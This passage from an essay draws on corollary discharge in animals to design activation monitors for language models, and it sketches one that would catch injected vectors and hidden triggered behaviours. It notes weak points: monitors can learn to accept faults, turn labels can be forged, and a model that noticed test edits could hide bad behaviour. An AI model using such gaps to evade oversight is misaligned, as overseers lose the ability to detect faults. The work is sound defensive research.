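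Oh and colleagues found that the method rejected 54.4% of all the actions it checked. As a detector, it was selective only at the end of a task, where it rejected the final action in 20.7% of the tasks that failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded. A rejection adds little cost if the agent only has to draft a new action, but on three of the four models tested, the whole procedure cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as running the agent without verification. The most common remaining error was a required change that the agent never made, which often leaves no proposed action to check.

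## Which parts of the biological mechanism carry over

The small agents that react to a false echo come closest to an animal's comparator, but their training included false echoes from the start. Nobody designed large language models around a comparator. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, include corollary discharge among five examples of brain circuits that might inform future AI. They write that none of these insights is currently central to AI development, and that nobody yet knows which biological details are essential and which are accidents of evolution.

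The first table lists the parts of the mechanism in animals and people. It leaves out the cricket, whose corollary discharge blocks hearing without predicting a sound, and monkey eye movements, in which the copy updates a location instead of cancelling a signal.

| Part | Electric fish finding prey | Monkey turning its head | Person touching themselves | Person speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | to emit a pulse | to the neck muscles | to the hand | to speak, aloud or silently |
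| Destination of the copy | electrosensory lobe | probably the cerebellum | probably the cerebellum | hearing areas |
| Prediction | the receptors' response to the pulse | feedback from the neck, motion of the head | time and place of the touch | sound of the words |
| Returning signal | from the skin | from the neck and inner ear | the touch | the sound, or nothing in inner speech |
| Learning | at synapses, within minutes | over about 50 movements | over hundreds of touches | disputed |
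| Use of the error | finding prey, correcting the prediction | steadying the body | setting how strong the touch feels | perhaps recognising one's own voice |

The entries for speech are the least certain. *An EMG study of the lip muscles during covert auditory verbal hallucinations* (2014) cites brain scans in which frontal areas influence the temporal lobes during inner speech, but notes doubts about whether such predictions can adapt or generalise.

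The second table does the same for the artificial cases.

| Part | Word placed in the model's turn | Vector added to the activations | Outside detector | Small agents with an echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | perhaps the answer the model had prepared | none known | none, or the prompt | the chosen symbol |
| Destination of the copy | stays in stored activations | none known | the detector, if it uses the prompt | the agent's internal state |
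| Prediction | a word or topic | perhaps only a default "no" | typical activations, or those for this prompt | the echo |
| Returning signal | the text | the altered activations | the actual activations | the echo |
| Learning | by-product of chat training | by-product of preference training, or from examples | from trusted inputs, then frozen | from frequent random errors |
| Use of the error | an answer, if someone asks | an answer, if someone asks | an alarm | sending another symbol |

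### A label instead of a copy

Today's language models have no clear counterpart to the efference copy. The nearest candidate is a distinct internal representation that some models form for text in their own turn. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compare it with corollary discharge. They placed the same text in a conversation as a message from the model, the user or the system, changing only the label. In 13 of 25 open models, the text had a distinct representation when it was labelled as the model's own. Seven of those 13 could also recognise such messages as their own when asked, some only after reasoning. None of the other 12 could.

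Li and colleagues then edited the mark along eight directions per layer. When they replaced the values for a message in the model's turn with those it would have had as a user's message, the models claimed the message as their own at most 7% of the time. The opposite edit made models claim user messages, though the effect was sometimes small.

However, text in the model's turn can come from someone else. The chat software's label determines whether text is marked as the model's own, whereas a corollary discharge has to derive from a command. The mormyrid's gate can also get the source wrong, since it blocks any pulse that arrives at the right moment, but the fish's own command sets that moment. Anyone who can write into the model's turn can get their text marked as the model's.

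Some self-recognition works without the label. G. and Lindsey tested OLMo-3-32B at several stages of training. After the model learned to imitate example answers, it was more certain when reading its own text than other models' text, but only when the text was labeled as the assistant's turn. After preference training, it was also more certain without the label. This difference in certainty might come from the style or predictability of the text, so it isn't evidence of an efference copy either.

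Developers could give a model a real efference copy, because the program that samples the tokens can identify exactly which ones it sampled. The program could keep a list of them, or add a small vector to the input for each sampled token but not for prefilled ones. The model would need training to use the vector. If an attacker couldn't change the list, checking it would be a more reliable way to find out who wrote a word than asking the model.

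### Predictions, feedback and correction

Language models already predict their next token, and fine-tuning can teach them to predict some properties of their answers. They get little feedback about their own activations, but training can supply more. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained *mixture-of-experts* models to answer questions about their own routing. In these models, a router at each layer sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, or experts. A typical question was which expert the router at layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". The text doesn't contain the answer, and a random guess is right 0.4% of the time in a model with 256 experts per layer.

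The models learned to answer most types of question, but not questions about how the router had divided its weight among the experts. When two experts ranked almost equally, the models could usually name one of them but couldn't tell which one the router had chosen. When Geiping changed the routing artificially, which had never happened in training, accuracy mostly stayed above chance, except when a random expert replaced the top one.

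Geiping compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. The ability corresponds to the returning signal rather than the efference copy, much like the feedback from a monkey's neck. A comparator would also need a prediction of which expert the router should have chosen.

AI systems can learn predictions, but a small prediction error doesn't mean that they have learned the right thing. Scherr and colleagues used a copy of the action as a teaching signal, which at least forces a network to represent what the action did. Without such a constraint, a world model that predicts its own encoding of the next image can reduce its error to zero by encoding every image identically. Wang and colleagues found that world models trained only on prediction planned about as badly as random movement. On one task, the models succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 14% for random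 movement. A monitor that could change the activations it predicts might fail in the same way.

Current AI models mostly lack the part of the mechanism that uses the prediction error. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) lists the lack of explicit closed-loop control as one cause of safety worries about large models, and proposes adding actions, compositional structure and episodic memory. Some models do represent how surprising a token was and become less certain after a surprise, so *Bridging the Gap* (2025) goes too far in arguing that current models have no built-in self-monitoring.

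AI systems that monitor themselves usually don't use what they detect to correct anything. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* gives a thermometer as an example of something that is sensitive but doesn't act on what it measures. A thermostat does act, yet nobody calls it a self-monitor, so a closed loop is necessary but not sufficient for self-monitoring. The models fine-tuned to detect injected vectors are like thermometers, since they reported the injections but were no better at resisting them.

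Developers can act on the error from outside the model by stopping the task, generating another answer or calling a person. It is less clear whether the model should also receive the error. In their work on prefills, Wang and colleagues warn that some safety tests and safeguards depend on editing a model's output. A model that noticed the edits could hide bad behaviour during a test, or learn how the safeguards work. G. and Lindsey also see an advantage, because a model that recognises a prefill might resist attackers who use one to make it break its rules. Sending the error to a separate monitor first lets developers decide later whether to give it to the model.

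### What counts as the command

*Position* (2025), a paper that argues against calling intermediate text "thinking", distinguishes an agent's intermediate text from its tool calls and the results the tools return. A tool call is a fairly clear counterpart to a motor command because it acts on the outside world and the agent can't always undo it. The result resembles reafference. If an agent deletes three files, it can predict that the next directory listing will be three files shorter.

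The prediction has to include the delay between an action and its effect. *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* (2017) describes an engineering method for this, the *Smith predictor*. After a driver corrects the steering, the car doesn't return to its lane at once. As long as the deviation shrinks as predicted, the driver has no reason to infer that anything outside has changed. Likewise, an agent that starts a ten-minute software build shouldn't treat nine minutes without a result as an error.

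When a model only writes text, its plan may play the role of the command. G. and Lindsey collected 50 answers to each of the eight open questions from their prefill test. Answers from the chat version of Llama covered far fewer topics than those from the version without chat training, so the topic was largely set before the first word. When a prefill was about a different topic, the chat version was less certain over the next few hundred tokens than when the same prefill fitted the question.

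Within a single forward pass, the command is harder to find. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so any layer could count as the command for those after it. The choice determines which faults a monitor can detect. Suppose a monitor reads a number at layer 20 and predicts that the corresponding number at layer 40 will be twice as large:

| Change | Layer 20 | Prediction for layer 40 | Actual layer 40 | Error |
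|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 added at layer 30 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 added at layer 10 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The monitor treats the change at layer 10 as part of the command. Similarly, a monkey's brain treated stimulation of the colliculus, where the copy branches off, as one of its own commands, but it did not treat stimulation closer to the eye muscles this way.

A monitor should copy the command from a point before any fault it has to detect. For activations, the safest choice is the text itself, since every activation comes after it. Such a monitor can't detect malicious text, because it uses the text as its reference.

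### Ignoring oneself or inspecting oneself

Animals predict their own signals largely to ignore them, whereas a monitor has to examine what the AI system is doing. The same subtraction can serve both purposes. The comparator's error was *x* + (*r* - *p*), where *x* is the outside signal, *r* the self-caused signal and *p* the prediction. A fish looking for a worm needs *x*, and *r* - *p* is a nuisance. A monitor can also use *r* - *p*, because it shows when the system's activity departs from what the monitor expected.

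Animals also use this part of the error. When a motor made it harder for a monkey to turn its head, the monkey's neurons responded strongly to its own head movements until it learned the new relation between command and result.

Once a cell in the electrosensory lobe has cancelled the fish's own pulse, the cells that receive its output can't recover the pulse. A monitor, however, can subtract the expected part from a copy of the model's activations, leaving the model's own processing unchanged. It can also save the original activations whenever it raises an alarm, so that somebody can examine both the expected and unexpected parts.

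### Faults that the predictor learns

A mormyrid soon learns to cancel an outside signal that always follows its command. A monitor that keeps learning would likewise learn to cancel a lasting fault. Suppose it corrects 1% of its error after each conversation and raises an alarm when the error exceeds 1. If a fault of size 3 appears suddenly, the error falls below 1 after 110 conversations and the alarm stops, although the fault is still there.

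A slowly growing fault may never cause an alarm if the monitor keeps adapting to it. If the fault grows by *g* per conversation and the monitor corrects a fraction *η* of its error each time, the error settles at *g* / *η*, where growth and correction balance. With *g* = 0.005 and *η* = 0.01, the error stays at 0.5, half the alarm threshold of 1, however large the fault becomes. A frozen predictor would raise an alarm after about 200 conversations, when the total change exceeded the threshold.

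The obvious solution is to freeze the predictor. An animal can't do this because its body keeps changing, which makes old predictions wrong. A mormyrid's pulse, for example, can lengthen within days. But developers usually keep a language model's weights fixed between releases, so a frozen predictor can stay accurate until the next release. Johnston and colleagues make a related distinction between learning from unlabelled new data and using only trusted data. They compare the first to gradually improving a detector as anomalies turn up. They compare the second to catching a dangerous behaviour the first time it appears.

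A predictor that is frozen while the model keeps training would become outdated. Geiping tracked the correct answers to questions about internal states during training, and for most types of question, many answers changed. Recorded answers would have gone out of date, so Geiping recomputed them from the current weights at every step.

A smaller update may leave part of the predictor usable. Luo and colleagues trained their diffusion model on activations from the base version of Llama 8B, then replaced Llama's real activations with reconstructions. This raised Llama's loss by 0.051 in the base version and 0.086 in the chat version. The diffusion model still worked on the chat version, but its normal error was larger, so a monitor built on it would at least need a new threshold.

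Haselhorst and colleagues must build a new reference model for each model they audit, which takes about as much computation as a short round of instruction training. They need only a modest amount of data, since the detection signal in their tests usually levelled off after a few thousand matched prompts. The bigger risk is that a new predictor learns whatever faults the update introduced. Before replacing the old predictor, developers could run it on the updated model and inspect the prompts with the largest errors. Many of these errors would reflect intended changes, but someone would have reviewed them before the new predictor was trained on the updated model.

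### Faults that are already habits

Freezing the predictor doesn't help if it has already learned the fault, as the reference models of Haselhorst and colleagues learn habits. One could train the predictor only on examples of good processing. The method of Keenan and colleagues defines normal by a trusted set, whose contents a developer can choose. But if the model flatters every user who states an opinion, there are no good examples of such conversations to include. Keenan and colleagues also suggest that a developer who has collected examples of an anomaly can penalise answers that depend on the same parts of the network as those examples. This method detects resemblance to a known fault rather than surprise, so it could find a habit, but only if somebody had already noticed it.

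A developer can also compare the model's output with a standard instead of a prediction based on its habits. Suppose a model gives an essay 6 out of 10 when nobody claims to have written it, and 8 when the user does. A predictor that has learned the model's habits predicts 8 in the second case, so it registers no error. If the developer requires the same mark for both versions, the expected value is 6 and the error is 2 every time. This works even if the model has never given an unbiased mark to an essay by the user. But the developer has to suspect flattery and know which detail of the prompt shouldn't affect the mark, so the method can't detect habits that nobody has thought of.

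### Experiments that carry over

The methods of the biological experiments may be more useful for AI than the circuits they revealed. Experimenters can start a model from the same state as often as they like, change any activation and record all the others. Singh and colleagues similarly contrast models, whose internal computations are fully observable, with human subjects, whose mechanisms researchers have to infer from behaviour.

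Rotating a fly's head reversed the visual feedback from its own turns. A similar test could reverse the feedback from an agent's tool. Suppose an agent opens a valve by 10 units, which should raise the flow by 10. The prediction error is -10 if the tool reports no change and -20 if it reports a fall of 10. An agent that predicts the flow from its command should therefore react about twice as strongly to the reversed result as to no change.

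Reversed feedback alone wouldn't prove that the agent makes a prediction, as Mittelstaedt realised with the fly. An agent that opens the valve further whenever the flow falls would also go out of control. The experimenters could therefore nudge the flow up or down while the agent opens the valve. Like the fruit fly, an agent that makes a prediction should respond differently to a change in the direction its own action would cause than to a change in the opposite direction.

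The world-model tests by Wang and colleagues keep the result fixed and change the action. The same check would suit a monitor that conditions on the prompt as its command. If a developer pairs a set of activations with the wrong prompt, the monitor's prediction error should rise. If it hardly rises, the monitor is predicting typical activations without using the prompt.

Paralysing a fish isolated the copy from the feedback, because commands continued while the pulses stopped. G. and Lindsey similarly swapped the stored vectors of the question while leaving the answer unchanged. Llama usually reported a prefill when the vectors and the answer didn't match, which suggests that it compares them. The swap isolates the copy less cleanly than paralysis does, because the stored vectors also contain the question. The edits by Li and colleagues are more specific, since they alter only a few directions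 that mark the model's turn.

Tests of internal changes also need equally unusual inputs, as in the comparison of injected vectors with prompts that tell a model it is obsessed. One way to match them is to choose prompts that move the activations as far from their average as the injection does. A detector that compares activations with a fixed average would flag both, but a monitor that accounts for the prompt should flag only the injection.

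Another check is whether the model could answer correctly from the input alone. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and co-workers in which models learned, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels calculated from their own activations. For some of the labels, a simple classifier given only the vectors of the input words did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues made other labels arbitrary, so that they no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label. Geiping guarded against this shortcut during training by giving less weight to answers that could be guessed from a lookup table of words.

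### A monitor as an illustration

The following illustrative design combines published methods, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It monitors one release of a language model and uses the conversation text as the command. A frozen reference model reads the same text and predicts the monitored model's activations at several layers. As in Haselhorst and colleagues' work, the reference is a trusted public model, fine-tuned on ordinary prompts to match the monitored one.

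At the end of the prompt and at regular points in the answer, the monitor calculates

*D*² = (*h* - *ĥ*(*x*))ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* - *ĥ*(*x*))

*D* is the Mahalanobis distance with the prediction for the current text, *ĥ*(*x*), in place of a fixed mean. *Σ* describes the reference's usual errors. A conversation's score is its highest *D*.

To set the threshold, the developer scores 100,000 ordinary conversations held out from training and takes the 100th-highest score. About 0.1% of ordinary conversations will then trigger an alarm, which is still far too many for a rare danger unless further checks follow. The threshold has to apply to whole conversations, because if each of 50 points in a conversation had a false positive rate of 0.1% and the errors were independent, 4.9% of conversations would trigger an alarm.

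After an alarm, an exact copy of the monitored model reads the same text to test whether the weights and text alone can produce the unusual activations. The table uses invented numbers for a single activation, with an alarm when the reference is wrong by more than 8.

| Situation | Actual | Reference | Exact copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 43 | 42 | 43 | no alarm |
| Odd but harmless prompt | 71 | 66 | 71 | no alarm |
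| Someone adds a vector | 55 | 42 | 43 | alarm, and the copy disagrees |
| A trigger activates a hidden behaviour | 55 | 42 | 55 | alarm, but the copy agrees |
| Habitual flattery | 60 | 60 | 60 | no alarm |

The monitor should catch most large changes made from outside while the model runs, and the exact copy would identify them as external. Running the copy on every conversation would also reveal smaller changes but would take more computation. Geiping found that tiny rounding differences in mixture-of-experts models can send a token to another expert, so comparisons with the copy need to allow some mismatch in these models. Replaying the recorded routing would avoid some false alarms but could hide a fault in the router.

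The monitor would catch only some unusual processes that produce ordinary outputs. It would work best on a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger. It would probably not detect a model that copies 504 from a note instead of multiplying 36 by 14, because the note is part of the text and the reference would have learned that models copy from notes. It would miss habitual faults such as flattery altogether, so developers would still have to test for these with paired prompts like the two versions of the essay.

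The largest uncertainty is whether the reference would be accurate enough in real use. Haselhorst and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured activations only at the last token of the prompt. Behaviours that began several tokens into the answer still produced a signal there, but they have no evidence for behaviours that start much later, for long reasoning or for much larger models. If the reference predicted 60 for the harmless odd prompt instead of the 66 in the table, that prompt would raise an alarm too, and the exact copy would match the monitored model, as it does for a hidden behaviour. A person would then have to read the conversation to tell the harmless prompt from a hidden behaviour.
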